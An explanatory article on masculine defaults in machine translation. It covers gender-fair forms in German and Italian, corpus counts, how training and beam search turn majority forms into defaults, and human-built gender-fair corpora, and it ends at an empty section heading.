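# Gender-fair parallel corpora and masculine defaults in machine translation

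## Gendered defaults in translation and the gender-fair alternatives

English often doesn't specify the gender of the people it mentions, as in "the student" or "the senators". Many other languages have separate masculine and feminine words for such people and no everyday form that covers both. Machine translation systems, which translate text automatically, mostly produce the masculine form when the source does not state gender. Researchers call this tendency the masculine default. Gender-fair language is an umbrella term for wording that does not impose a masculine or feminine form on people whose gender is unknown, mixed or non-binary (neither simply male nor simply female).

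In 2014, the historian of science Londa Schiebinger criticised the masculine default after putting one of her interviews through a commercial translation system. The output used masculine pronouns even though the text contained several feminine references to her (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021, *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*). She then invited Google and several language-processing experts to a workshop at Harvard, where they listened for about 20 minutes and answered, "We can fix that!" *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) starts from that promise, reviews 133 papers and concludes that no simple technical fix exists.

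### How translation systems learn

A parallel corpus is a collection of sentences paired with their translations. A well-known example is Europarl, which pairs texts from the European Parliament across its languages.

A neural translation system is a neural network built only to translate and trained mainly on such pairs. In training, the network predicts the translation of a source sentence piece by piece and is adjusted to make the human translation more probable. How the system later translates "senators" therefore depends heavily on how translators in the corpus translated it. Most of these systems also translate each sentence in isolation. *Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that introduces "a young man" and continues: "Only later I realized that this person was a professor." A system that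 receives only the second sentence has no sign that the professor is a man.

A large language model (LLM) is a general text model. Developers train it mostly on single-language text, then train it further to follow instructions, including instructions to translate. Some also include parallel data in the training. An LLM can process long documents, and a user can ask it for gender-neutral wording or show it a few sample translations. A shortage of parallel sentences therefore affects neural translation systems directly and LLMs less directly.

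### Where languages mark gender

Turkish and Finnish have almost no gendered words beyond pairs such as "sister" and "brother". English also has gendered pronouns and a few nouns like "actress". In Italian, German, Spanish and French, every noun belongs to a gender class, and other words in the sentence agree with it. "She is a good friend" is "O iyi bir arkadaş" in Turkish, which could also mean "He is a good friend". In Spanish, it is "Ella es una buena amiga", and every word but the verb changes in "Él es un buen amigo", the sentence for a man.

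Italian marks gender on nouns, articles, adjectives and past participles. "I have never been there" becomes "Non sono mai stato" if the speaker is a man and "stata" if she is a woman, although the sentence contains no noun for a person. French participles can also change with gender ("il est arrivé", "elle est arrivée"). German marks gender on nouns, articles, pronouns and adjectives before a noun, but not on participles like these or on adjectives that follow the verb. The difference appears in mGeNTE, a test set of Europarl sentences that Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) built in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* to measure neutral translation. Annotators marked 802 different gendered words in its 1,500 Italian sentences and 613 in its 1,500 German ones.

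*Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" ("All the senators have been informed"), in which every word except the verb "sono" shows gender. "Tutti" (all), "i" (the), "senatori" (senators) and the participles "stati" (been) and "informati" (informed) are masculine plural. For a group of women, the sentence would be "Tutte le senatrici sono state informate".

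The neutral version is "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" ("Every member of the Senate has received the information"). "Ogni" (every) has one form for both genders but takes a singular noun, so the sentence changes from plural to singular. "Membro" (member) is grammatically masculine but applies to a person of any gender, and "del Senato" names the institution instead of the people. The verb changes from passive to active because a participle after "sono" agrees with the subject, while "ricevuto" after "ha" does not. Replacing individual words would not produce this sentence. The meaning also shifts slightly, since being informed is not quite the same as receiving a particular piece of information.

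Human translators also face source texts that leave gender unstated. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, but the translators into five languages with grammatical gender each made the character a man or a woman. Listing every option becomes impractical when a sentence mentions several people. "The professor helped the kid" has nine versions in Spanish if each noun can be masculine, feminine or non-binary ("profesor", "profesora", "profesore"; "niño", "niña", "niñe"). According to the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, Google Translate and DeepL offer alternatives for simple sentences, but only masculine and feminine ones.

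Occupational stereotypes can override the masculine default. In February 2025, both services translated two Finnish sentences with the genderless pronoun "hän" as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

### What a good translation does with different sources

An ambiguous source doesn't indicate the gender of a person it mentions. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) describes the difficulty as the target language implying a gender with no basis in the source. A good translation leaves the gender open. One mGeNTE sentence begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The original Europarl translations use the masculine "i pensionati" in Italian and "die Rentner" in German, while the neutral versions use "le persone pensionate" (pensioned people) and "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement). The neutral Spanish version opens with "Hay pensionistas que" (there are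 pensioners who), which avoids the masculine article "los" but weakens a statement about pensioners in general into one about some pensioners.

A gendered source sentence states the person's gender, and a good translation keeps it. "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance" needs "il Commissario" in Italian and "dem Herrn Kommissar" in German. The neutral German alternative "Kommissionsmitglied" (member of the Commission) is a neuter noun that takes the pronoun "es" (it), and it omits the gender the speaker stated. Half of mGeNTE's 1,500 sentences in each language have gendered sources, so a system that neutralised everything would fail on 750 of them.

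Piergentili and colleagues accept pronouns, titles such as "Mrs" and nouns such as "lady" as evidence of a person's gender. They do not accept names, because a name like Andrea is usually a man's in Italy and a woman's in Germany. They also do not accept every masculine noun, because English has a generic masculine, the use of masculine forms for people in general. "Men" refers to males in a sentence about a disease that is more common in men, but to humans in "Earth was pristine before men appeared", where they translate it as "esseri umani". When the meaning is uncertain, as it often is with "fishermen", they recommend the neutral form. They make an exception for speakers who describe themselves. If someone says "when I was a freshman", the translation should respect that choice of word.

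A source text may also refer to a non-binary person, typically with the English singular "they". A masculine or feminine form is then wrong in the translation, however common it is. A neutral wording avoids the error, and a newer form can make the person's gender visible if the person wants that. English "they" can also refer to someone whose gender the writer does not know, so a translator cannot tell from the pronoun alone which case applies.

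Lardelli and Gromann, in *Translating non-binary coming-out reports*, studied 41 German-language and 48 Italian-language articles about the singer Demi Lovato coming out as non-binary in an English tweet. About 49% of the German-language articles and 71% of the Italian ones misgendered Lovato at least in part. Many writers repeated the name or left "they" in English. In Italian, 29% of the renderings were "loro", which readers will take as a plural. The tweet also contained the adjective "proud", which has to show gender in Italian. Of the 15 articles that translated it, seven switched to an adverb, six replaced the ending with an asterisk and two used the new vowel ending "ə". The articles were about Lovato's coming out as non-binary, so the errors cannot come from a lack of information in the source.

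### Gender-fair forms in German and Italian

Writers who want to avoid the generic masculine have several strategies, which differ in how far they depart from existing grammar.

| Strategy | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-neutral wording | Studierende (students), Lehrkraft (teacher) | il personale docente (the teaching staff), chi scrive (whoever writes) |
| Paired forms | Leserinnen und Leser (readers) | i professori e le professoresse (the professors) |
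| Gender-inclusive characters | Leser\*innen, Student:in | uncommon, because symbols usually replace the ending |
| Neomorphemes | Studierx, Studentens (student) | maestrə (teacher), tutt\* (everyone) |
| Neopronouns | xier, dey, hen | ləi |

Gender-neutral wording uses only existing words and grammar. Piergentili and colleagues collected 30 institutional guidelines, half for English and half for Italian, and found methods that range from replacing a noun to restructuring the sentence. "Il cittadino deve allegare un documento" (the citizen must attach a document) can become the imperative "Allega un documento". Replacing only the noun often leaves other gendered words in the sentence. If "l'insegnante" (the teacher) replaces "il professore" in "Il professore è tenuto a rispondere" (the professor must answer), the participle "tenuto" is still masculine. Some nouns, such as "figlio" and "figlia"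 (son and daughter), have no convenient neutral substitute in Italian, and a phrase such as "person who was conceived or adopted" is hardly usable.

Paired forms name women and men side by side, which makes women visible but leaves out non-binary people. The Italian guidelines often recommend these forms, and most of those guidelines address only women and men.

A gender-inclusive form visibly includes all genders. The best-known German form uses the gender star, which separates the masculine noun or the stem from the feminine ending and represents genders other than male and female. Speakers pronounce it as a short pause. *Building Bridges* (2024), which presents a German test set, compares the masculine "Berater" (adviser) with the neutral "Beratende" and the inclusive "Berater\*in". It covers only neutral wording and inclusive characters because these are the most common approaches in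 German and the ones professional translators are most likely to adopt.

Neomorphemes are new word endings that replace masculine or feminine ones. One example is the Italian schwa, "ə", which, unlike the asterisk, stands for a vowel that speakers can pronounce. Some users write "ɜ" for the plural, while others use "ə" for both singular and plural. Neopronouns are newly coined pronouns, and German has no settled usage for them. Lardelli and Gromann list eleven sets of gender-fair pronouns, and some activists have designed systems with a fourth grammatical gender and new endings for articles and adjectives. Little gender-fair text exists, and because there are so many competing proposals, each form appears in only a fraction of it.

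How easily a gender-fair form fits a language depends on how that language forms feminine nouns. German usually adds "-in" to the masculine, as in "Leser" and "Leserin", so writers can put a star before the suffix and keep both words legible in "Leser\*in". Many Italian nouns change only the last vowel, and a schwa works well in its place, so "ragazzo" and "ragazza" (boy and girl) become "ragazzə". But many job titles end in "-tore" in the masculine and "-trice" in the feminine. Lardelli (2026) points out in *From Binary Defaults to Contextual Bias* that a writer who wants a schwa in "scrittore/scrittrice" (writer) has to choose "scrittorə" or "scrittricə", which bases the new form on either the masculine or the feminine.

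Italian pronouns are even harder to make gender-neutral. "Lui" (he) and "lei" (she) differ in the middle of the word, so there is no ending to replace. The object pronouns "lo" and "la" (him, her) can merge into "lə". But "gli" and "le" (to him, to her) have no common form, and if "lə" replaces these too, readers can no longer tell a direct object ("them") from an indirect object ("to them").

German articles are also difficult, because they change with grammatical case as well as gender. Writers have to choose between "der\*die", "die\*der" and the fused "di\*er", then make a matching choice for every other case. German possessives also show the owner's gender ("sein", "ihr"), while Italian "suo" does not. German's advantage over Italian is therefore in its nouns and uninflected participles, and a German sentence with many pronouns can be as awkward as an Italian one.

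### The claim about missing data

Schiebinger attributed the masculine default to frequency, arguing that systems produce "he" because the word occurs more often on the web. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) likewise ties the early masculine pronouns to their disproportionate share of the training data. On this account, a network trained on data that often pairs "senators" with "senatori", and hardly ever with "membri del Senato", will produce "senatori".

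If machine translation systems default to the masculine because they lack gender-fair example pairs, supplying those pairs should correct the default. Piergentili and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a model should ideally learn neutral translation from large sets of paired sentences, but that they knew of no training data with consistently neutral translations into a language with grammatical gender. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) described progress as "hindered by the lack of dedicated parallel data" and called such data necessary for adapting translation systems.

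Both papers argue that the pairs are needed, but they may not be enough. LLMs learn mostly from single-language text, yet *ConGA* (2026), a framework for annotating gender in translations, reports that two advanced LLM-based systems resolve ambiguous sources to the masculine far more often than to the feminine. It interprets this as evidence that the models apply a masculine rule of thumb and do not merely lack information. However, a model that had simply absorbed the frequencies of its training text would produce the same pattern, so counts of outputs cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues adds that models exaggerate the imbalances in their data, which the data alone does not explain.

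Gender-fair training data also has to teach more than new words. A system trained on neutral pairs must replace the generic masculine for pensioners but keep the masculine for a Commissioner who is a man. A German corpus full of gender stars would not show how to translate "they" for someone who uses the pronoun "dey".

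## Counts of existing text and how training turns a majority into a default

If the masculine default comes from frequency, parallel corpora should contain far more masculine than feminine or neutral translations of ambiguous sources. To check this directly, someone would have to read every sentence in a corpus, pick out the ambiguous sources, and sort their human translations into masculine, feminine and neutral. Several published counts instead measure things that are easier to find, such as words like "father" or the gender of a speaker. Most show more men than women, but none gives the share of neutral translations.

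### Counts of words, sentences and speakers

The broadest count, in *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023), covers 55 languages. It started from a list of about ten common English nouns in each of three classes: masculine ("man", "father"), feminine ("woman", "mother") and unspecified ("person", "parent"). Native speakers translated the list and added inflected forms. A program then counted the matches in a text and divided that number by the total number of words.

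The team ran the program on two test sets used at WMT, an annual conference and competition for machine translation. FLORES-200 contains sentences based on Wikipedia, and NTREX-128 contains sentences from news articles. Both include human translations from English. The team also ran the program on a sample of 100,000 documents per language from Common Crawl, a large snapshot of the web. The table shows matches as a percentage of all words.

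| Text | Masculine | Feminine | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES, English | 0.065 | 0.121 | 0.379 |
| FLORES, average of languages | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.302 |
| NTREX, English | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.379 |
| NTREX, average of languages | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.329 |
| Common Crawl, English | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.243 |
| Common Crawl, average of languages | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.251 |

On average, masculine words outnumber feminine ones by 12% to 24%. This lead is small, and English FLORES reverses it, with almost twice as many feminine matches as masculine ones. Muller and colleagues describe Common Crawl as training data because developers use it to train language and translation models. But Common Crawl is single-language text, and FLORES and NTREX are test sets, so a system would not normally learn to translate from any of the three.

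The list also leaves out occupations and pronouns, where most generic masculines occur. Muller and colleagues call it a harmful error to translate "they are professors" as "ils sont professeurs", yet their program would count no masculine words in the French sentence. In German FLORES, the percentages amount to about 25 feminine and 13 masculine words in a text of 21,922 words. The same text could contain any number of generic masculines such as "Forscher" (researchers) without changing those figures. Some matches are also wrong or unclear, because Vietnamese "ba" means both "father" and "three", and Spanish "padres" can mean "fathers" or "parents".

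One NTREX headline reads "shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in california". The headline doesn't state the child's gender, but the Spanish translation has "un niño de 13 años" (a 13-year-old boy) and the Catalan one has "un nen" (a boy). The translators may have learned the gender from the rest of the article. A system trained on the sentence pair without the article would still learn to translate an ambiguous source with a masculine noun.

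*Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger imbalance in a real parallel corpus, the English–German WMT18 training data. The researchers searched the English side for words from a published list of gendered words, and dropped sentences that contained none or had words of both genders. This left 415,401 masculine and 86,431 feminine sentences, a ratio of almost five to one.

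However, these counts come from gendered source sentences, so they show how often the corpus mentions men and women, not how German translators translated words like "pensioners" or "students". Lee and colleagues needed a balanced set for a training experiment, so they randomly discarded masculine sentences until the masculine and feminine groups each had 86,431. This balances "he" and "she" but adds no gender-neutral German.

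The speaker's gender matters because "I am happy" is "je suis heureux" in French when a man says it and "je suis heureuse" when a woman does. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) matched sentences from Europarl with information about the members of the European Parliament who spoke them. Men spoke 67.39% of the 1.44 million English–French sentences. Women's share was 32% or 33% in all ten language pairs they studied, because the pairs contain largely the same speeches.

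The two-to-one ratio of male to female speakers in Europarl is a poor guide to the ratio of masculine to feminine word forms. When a woman says "the citizens", the French version often uses the masculine "les citoyens". Her gender affects the translation only where she describes herself, and Europarl contains few sentences in the first person singular.

### Gender-fair forms in ordinary text

A program cannot count generic masculines by their form, because only context distinguishes them from masculines that refer to men. *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the German word "Wissenschaftler" (scientists). The word refers to men in "drei Wissenschaftler und eine Wissenschaftlerin" (three male scientists and one female scientist), but to scientists in general in "die Wissenschaftler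 sind sich bislang nicht einig" (the scientists do not yet agree).

They therefore annotated 261 German press texts by hand, 184 from the news agency DPA and the rest from three magazines. They marked every word that would have to change in a gender-inclusive version, including articles and adjectives that agree with a noun. On average, these made up less than 1% of words. The DPA reports in the sample average 266 words, so at that rate fewer than three words per report would change.

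An editor building a gender-fair corpus could therefore keep almost all of an existing German translation and change only a few words. But a system trained on the edited text could get more than 99% of the words right without learning any of the changes. The figure applies to German press texts, and the Italian example about the senators shows that a neutral version can require restructuring the sentence.

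Müller-Spitzer and colleagues measured how much text would change if it were made gender-fair, not how often writers already use gender-fair forms. They deliberately chose texts from 2006 to 2020, before DPA announced that it would switch to gender-neutral language. They say there are few quantitative studies of symbols such as the gender star, and cite two, from 2021 and 2023. Since usage is changing, the age of a corpus will affect how many gender-fair forms it contains.

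A program can find "Leser\*innen" by searching for the star. Neutral rewording is much harder to find because it consists of ordinary words. A word list could include "Lehrkraft" (teacher) and "Studierende" (students), but no list will identify "Allega un documento" (attach a document) as a neutral version of "the citizen must attach a document". To count that example, a program would have to compare the translation with its source and detect that the translator avoided a gendered noun. Word lists therefore miss much of the gender-neutral text that a corpus may contain, so a low count of gender-fair forms doesn't prove that neutral translations are absent.

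Corpora built specifically for gender-fair translation are easier to look for. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) wrote that they knew of no dedicated parallel corpus of English and gender-inclusive Polish, and they built one with 2,488 human-written pairs. They point out that LLMs usually learn from conventional parallel texts, which rarely show how the two languages differ in marking gender.

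### How training reproduces proportions

None of the corpora counted here is entirely masculine, but systems choose the masculine for ambiguous sources most of the time. How systems learn and then select a translation can explain much of the difference.

For each piece of a translation (a word or part of a word), the network in a neural translation system calculates a probability from the source sentence x and the pieces already written. The probability of a whole translation y is the product:

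p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

During training, the network receives a penalty of −log p(y | x) for each sentence pair, where p(y | x) is the probability it gives the human translation y of the source sentence x. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose that the same ambiguous source occurs many times in a corpus, and that q(y) is the share of occurrences with translation y. The average penalty for this source is:

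L = −Σ q(y) log p(y | x)

This can be split into two sums:

L = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y | x)]

The left-hand sum depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The right-hand sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when p(y | x) = q(y) for every translation. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus.

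For example, suppose that 80% of the translations are masculine and 20% feminine. A network that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average penalty of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). If it gives each form 50%, the penalty is 0.69. If it gives the masculine 99%, the penalty rises to 0.93, because it gives only 1% to the feminine form, which appears in one translation out of five. The training objective therefore penalizes a network for exaggerating the majority.

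Real training only approximates this. Most sentences occur once, so the network has to generalise from similar sentences, and q then describes a group of sources that the network treats alike. Many developers also use label smoothing, which moves a small part of the target probability from the correct piece to all the others. This makes the probabilities more even, but the most common option remains the most probable.

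Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) found in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* that networks trained without label smoothing come close to human proportions when they choose each piece of the translation at random according to the probabilities they assign, a method called sampling. The frequencies of words and short phrases in the output differed from those in human translations about as much as two sets of human translations differed from each other. The share of sentences copied largely unchanged from the source was also nearly the same as in the training data.

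### How decoding favours the majority

Most neural translation systems search for the likeliest translation rather than sampling one at random, because users want one good translation. This step is called decoding. Searching improves quality considerably. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, it raised a fully trained model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, by 14 points compared with sampling.

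The simplest method is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable piece at every step. Beam search keeps several unfinished translations, often four or five. It extends each by one piece, keeps the most probable results and repeats this until the translations are complete. It then outputs the most probable translation.

If a network gives the masculine a 70% probability and the feminine 30% for an ambiguous source, sampling 1,000 times produces about 700 masculine translations, while searching for the most probable translation produces the masculine all 1,000 times. In real text, the probabilities vary with the rest of the sentence, so the output is nearly but not completely uniform. The feminine appears where it is more probable, which is consistent with systems that choose "she" for a nurse.

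LLMs often use sampling, usually with a temperature setting that controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the model uses its probabilities as they are. A lower temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A choice between 70% and 30% becomes about 84% and 16% at a temperature of 0.5, and about 97% and 3% at 0.25. A temperature of zero is the same as greedy decoding.

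LLMs' probabilities match corpus proportions less reliably, because further training on instructions and on answers that people like can shift the probabilities in either direction. Given those probabilities, selecting the most likely option still has the same effect.

### Why more neutral data may not produce neutral output

Neutral translations have a further disadvantage because there are usually many ways to write one. In an example with invented figures, the translators in corpus A mostly used the masculine for an ambiguous source, and the few neutral translations have five different wordings. In corpus B, neutral translation is the most common choice, but it is split equally among eight wordings.

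| Invented corpus | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral in total | Neutral wordings | Share of each neutral wording | Likeliest translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 20% | 5 | 4% | Masculine |
| B | 35% | 25% | 40% | 8 | 5% | Masculine |

In corpus B, 65% of translations are not masculine, but a system that picks the most probable string would still produce the masculine every time. The masculine string is seven times as probable as any single neutral string, and the feminine string is five times as probable as any neutral one.

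If N neutral translations are divided equally among k wordings, each wording outnumbers M masculine translations only if N/k is greater than M. With eight wordings and 1,000 masculine translations, this requires more than 8,000 neutral translations. If all translators used the same neutral wording, 1,001 would be enough.

The example is simplified because it gives the masculine translation only one wording. Masculine translations also vary in their other words, such as the word used for "excellent". But neutral translations vary in those words too, so they are still split among more wordings.

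This kind of division occurs in real gender-inclusive text. Polish has gendered verb forms, and Wróblewska and Żuk's annotators could write "they walked" as "szli i szły", "szli/szły" or "sz\*li/ły". In the texts they rewrote, about 38% of the changes joined the masculine and feminine forms with a conjunction or similar link, about 25% used a star, 15% used a slash, and 22% were neutral or feminine expressions. No strategy had a majority, even though everyone followed the same project guidelines.

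Translation systems write one piece at a time, so neutral wordings that start with the same word combine their probabilities at that first step. Suppose all eight neutral wordings in corpus B start with the same word, and the masculine and feminine translations each start with a different word. The shared neutral word then has a probability of 40%, against 35% for the first word of the masculine translation. Greedy decoding would choose the neutral word and produce a neutral translation.

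Beam search with four candidates would also keep the masculine opening. Once the neutral wordings diverge, each has only 5% while the masculine has 35%, so the more thorough search produces the masculine in this example.

Actual wordings overlap only in part. The masculine "die Rentner" (the pensioners) and the neutral "die Menschen in Rente" both start with "die", so the network chooses between them at the second word. "Menschen" then has the combined probability of "die Menschen in Rente" and "die Menschen im Ruhestand", which both mean people in retirement. "Die Personen im Ruhestand" doesn't contribute to it. "Leser\*innen" and "Leser:innen" both start with the masculine "Leser" and differ only in the star or colon that follows.

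Adding neutral pairs to a training corpus therefore may not make a neutral translation the most likely output. The result depends on how many masculine translations of similar sources the corpus already contains and on how consistently the neutral ones are worded. A small corpus with one fixed wording for each common noun could have more effect than a larger one in which every translator chose a different wording. However, the text would be monotonous, and the fixed wording would fit some sentences poorly.

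Another option is to tell the system the speaker's gender. Vanmassenhove and colleagues put a label, such as "FEMALE", in front of each English Europarl sentence, so the network could learn separate proportions of masculine and feminine forms for men and women. For French, this raised the BLEU score from 37.8 to 39.3, and the system correctly wrote "je suis heureuse" where the unlabelled one had "heureux". It still made mistakes, including a masculine "embarassé" (embarrassed) for a woman.

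A label for neutral translations could work in the same way. The labelled pairs would include hardly any masculine translations, so whichever of the eight wordings came first would be neutral. On this reasoning, separating the neutral pairs from the rest of the corpus matters as much as how many there are.

### Experiments with decoding

Roberts and colleagues compared beam search with sampling in earlier neural systems for German–English translation, and measured how many of the occurrences of "she" and "her" in the human translations also appeared in the output. Sampling reproduced 35% of the occurrences of "she" and 33% of those of "her", while beam search reproduced only 4% and 2%. Beam search also replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often than sampling did, and never did the reverse.

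This comparison exaggerates the effect of the search. Beam search gives better BLEU scores, so Roberts and colleagues trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data to give both systems the same score of 16.2. A barely trained model may miss feminine pronouns for reasons unrelated to decoding.

Their results with fully trained models are stronger evidence. In translation from German and French into English, beam search increased the share of masculine pronouns, which were more common in the training data. In translation from English into German, it increased the share of "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is more common than "er" (he). Beam search thus increases the share of whichever form is more frequent, whether or not that form is masculine.

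Sentence structure shows a similar pattern. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) reports that, in three language pairs, beam search produced less varied structures than sampling and more often kept the structure of the source. The difference was largest for structures that sampling kept about 40% to 50% of the time. This fits the calculation above, in which an option with less than half of the probability can still be the most likely.

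The study suggests another problem for neutral translations, though it doesn't deal with gender. The neutral Italian sentence about the senators departs from the structure of its English source, while the masculine translation follows it closely. A search that favours familiar structures would disfavour the neutral version even if the system had no gender bias.

Rare words also become rarer in machine translation output. In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) trained several systems on about 1.5 million Europarl sentences per language pair, then had them translate the English sentences from that training data. The French human translations contained about 131,000 different word forms. About 67% of these never appeared in the output of a system with the Transformer design, the basis of most current models, compared with about 34% for an older statistical system.

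The systems had seen these exact sentences in training, so unfamiliar content cannot explain the loss. The size of the loss is less certain, because the researchers trained the neural systems on whole words. Most neural systems build rare words from smaller pieces, and those tested were at a disadvantage without this.

Human translators translated "picture" into Spanish as "imagen", "imágenes", "visión", "foto" and several other words. Every system used "imagen", the most common translation, more often than the humans did. "Imágenes" remained frequent, the other words declined and the rarest disappeared. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain the overuse of masculine forms, but they did not measure gender. If they are right, occasional neutral wordings in a corpus would disappear as the rarest words for "picture" did.

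One way to recover less probable translations is to look further down the list of candidates that beam search produces. *First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) found little variation in gender among these candidates. For "The assistant hired the driver as he offered an excellent service", the four most likely German translations included three different words for "excellent". All four used the masculine "der Assistent", although the English sentence doesn't state the assistant's gender.

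Saunders and colleagues tried two remedies without retraining the system. They reranked the candidate translations to find one whose gender matched a pronoun in the source. They also ran a second search that could change only the gender of words in the original translation, for example from "el médico" to "la médica" (the doctor). The table shows the percentage of correctly gendered translations on WinoMT, a test set of English sentences that each contain an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The system used 20 candidates and the test set's record of which person the pronoun referred to.

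| Target language | Ordinary beam search | Reranked | Gender variants added and reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59.0 | 74.3 | 84.2 |
| Spanish | 46.4 | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Hebrew | 46.8 | 59.3 | 65.3 |

When a separate program had to identify whom the pronoun referred to, the best results fell only slightly, to 81.8% for German, 63.5% for Spanish and 62.8% for Hebrew. The translation network and its training data did not change, so many of the original errors came from how the system selected its output rather than from missing feminine forms.

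The method works less well as a model for neutral translation. It changes the endings of words already in the sentence, so it can turn "senatori" into "senatrici" but not into "membri del Senato". Saunders and colleagues tested whether reranking could find new gendered forms, using 1,826 WinoMT sentences with the pronoun "they". They added one version with placeholders for a new article and noun ending to each list of masculine German translations. Reranking selected the right version in 92% of cases. But the researchers had to insert those versions themselves, and they described building a system that produces such forms as an open research problem.

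## Corpora written, post-edited and annotated by people

Several research teams have paid translators and linguists to write the gender-fair translations that ordinary parallel corpora may lack. Most of the resulting corpora are small and intended for testing.

### What gender-fair training data would contain

The core of a gender-fair parallel corpus would be ambiguous source sentences with gender-fair translations, since a system can't learn such translations from masculine examples. In the Europarl sentences that Savoldi and colleagues collected for mGeNTE, most gendered words in translations of ambiguous sources were masculine forms used for people in general, such as the words for "citizens" and "colleagues". The team had looked for sentences with gendered translations, so the corpus can't be used to estimate how often Europarl's translators chose neutral wording.

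Corpora also need source sentences that specify gender, with translations that keep it. *Glitter* (Pranav, Hackenbuchner et al., 2025) gives the example of a group of transgender women whom a translation calls "Patient\*innen" instead of "Patientinnen" (female patients). The inclusive form erases a gender that the source states, which is especially hurtful to people whose gender others often fail to recognise. A system trained only on gender-fair translations would have no examples showing it how to avoid this error.

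A system trained only on sentences about people might even change words for objects. In *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) warn of outputs such as "tavol\*" for "tavolo" (table), so the data should also include sentences without people.

Corpora need separate examples of sentences about non-binary people. Some non-binary people choose neopronouns or neomorphemes to state their identity openly. Each example would have to pair a source sentence that makes this identity clear with a translation that uses the person's own forms.

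Each source should have several acceptable translations, because a test with only one reference could mark a good translation as wrong, and because readers disagree about which gender-fair forms they want. In training, however, this variety spreads a model's probability across many wordings, so each translation would need a label for its type of gender-fair language.

The data also needs to include surrounding sentences, because they can show a person's gender, as with the professor whom an earlier sentence introduces as a young man. In one Glitter passage, "Patients face the acute shock of the diagnosis" is ambiguous alone, but the preceding sentence is about a woman's wellbeing, so the German translation has the feminine "Patientinnen". In another, "travellers" explore unfamiliar places, and the next sentence mentions "the journeys of these women". In a corpus of separate sentences, both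 cases would be ambiguous, and a model trained on it would learn the wrong translation for the patients.

The data should cover several kinds of text and several language pairs. Piergentili and colleagues translate a sentence about being surrounded by friends as "Mi piace che intorno a me siano presenti persone che considero mie amiche" (I like that there are people around me whom I consider my friends). Such long neutral phrases may suit parliamentary text but not chat messages. Examples also don't fully carry over between languages, since "child" needs a masculine or feminine noun in Italian ("bambino", "bambina"), while German has the neuter "das Kind" for any child.

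### Who chooses the forms

Before translators can write gender-fair references, someone has to decide which forms they should use. When Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues began to develop a gender-fair system for German, they had no training data and didn't know which form to choose. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023) describes the three-day workshop they then held in Austria with 21 people: ten translators, six machine translation experts and five queer or non-binary people, though some belonged to more than one group.

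They argue that these groups should be involved because machine translation affects them. Non-binary people may never use a translation system, yet its output can misgender them in texts that others read. Translators both use the systems and produce translations used to train them. A form that engineers choose because it is easy to generate could be unacceptable to the people it describes.

The participants did not agree on a form. In a vote, ten preferred gender-inclusive language and ten preferred gender-neutral language. When three mixed groups each had to choose a strategy, they made three different choices:

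- One group proposed a gradual change, from naming women and men, to characters such as the star, and then to neutral wording.
- Another chose the ending "-ens", from "Mensch" (human being), as in "Lesens" (reader). It is easy to pronounce but looks like a German genitive and does not distinguish singular from plural.
- The last group chose the SYLVAIN system, which adds a fourth grammatical gender with forms such as "Lesernin" (reader) and the pronoun "nin". It preserves more information, but using "nin" for an English "they" of unknown gender could wrongly assign that gender to someone.

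One participant summed up the problem as "one size fails all". The workshop concluded that users should be able to choose the form and that the system should suggest one from context where possible. This would change the usual design, which gives each source sentence one translation. Participants also wanted to avoid outing people by revealing their gender identity without their consent.

The workshop participants knew the subject well but disagreed about the right form, so more data in a single form would not satisfy all of them. Some wanted fewer competing forms because this would make training texts easier to produce. Others saw a conflict between a fixed standard and forms that queer and non-binary people are still developing. The workshop had 21 participants, only five of them from the queer and non-binary group, which is too few to estimate how common each preference is among German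 speakers.

Workshop participants also rewrote profiles of fictional characters such as Pippi Longstocking in gender-fair German, and those familiar with such language found this harder than writing a new text. Gendered details are easy to overlook in an existing text. For instance, "Meerjungfrau" (mermaid) contains the word for a maiden, and one solution was "Meerwesen" (sea being). Most of the corpora below consist of rewritten translations, so their makers also risked overlooking such details.

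### GeNTE and mGeNTE

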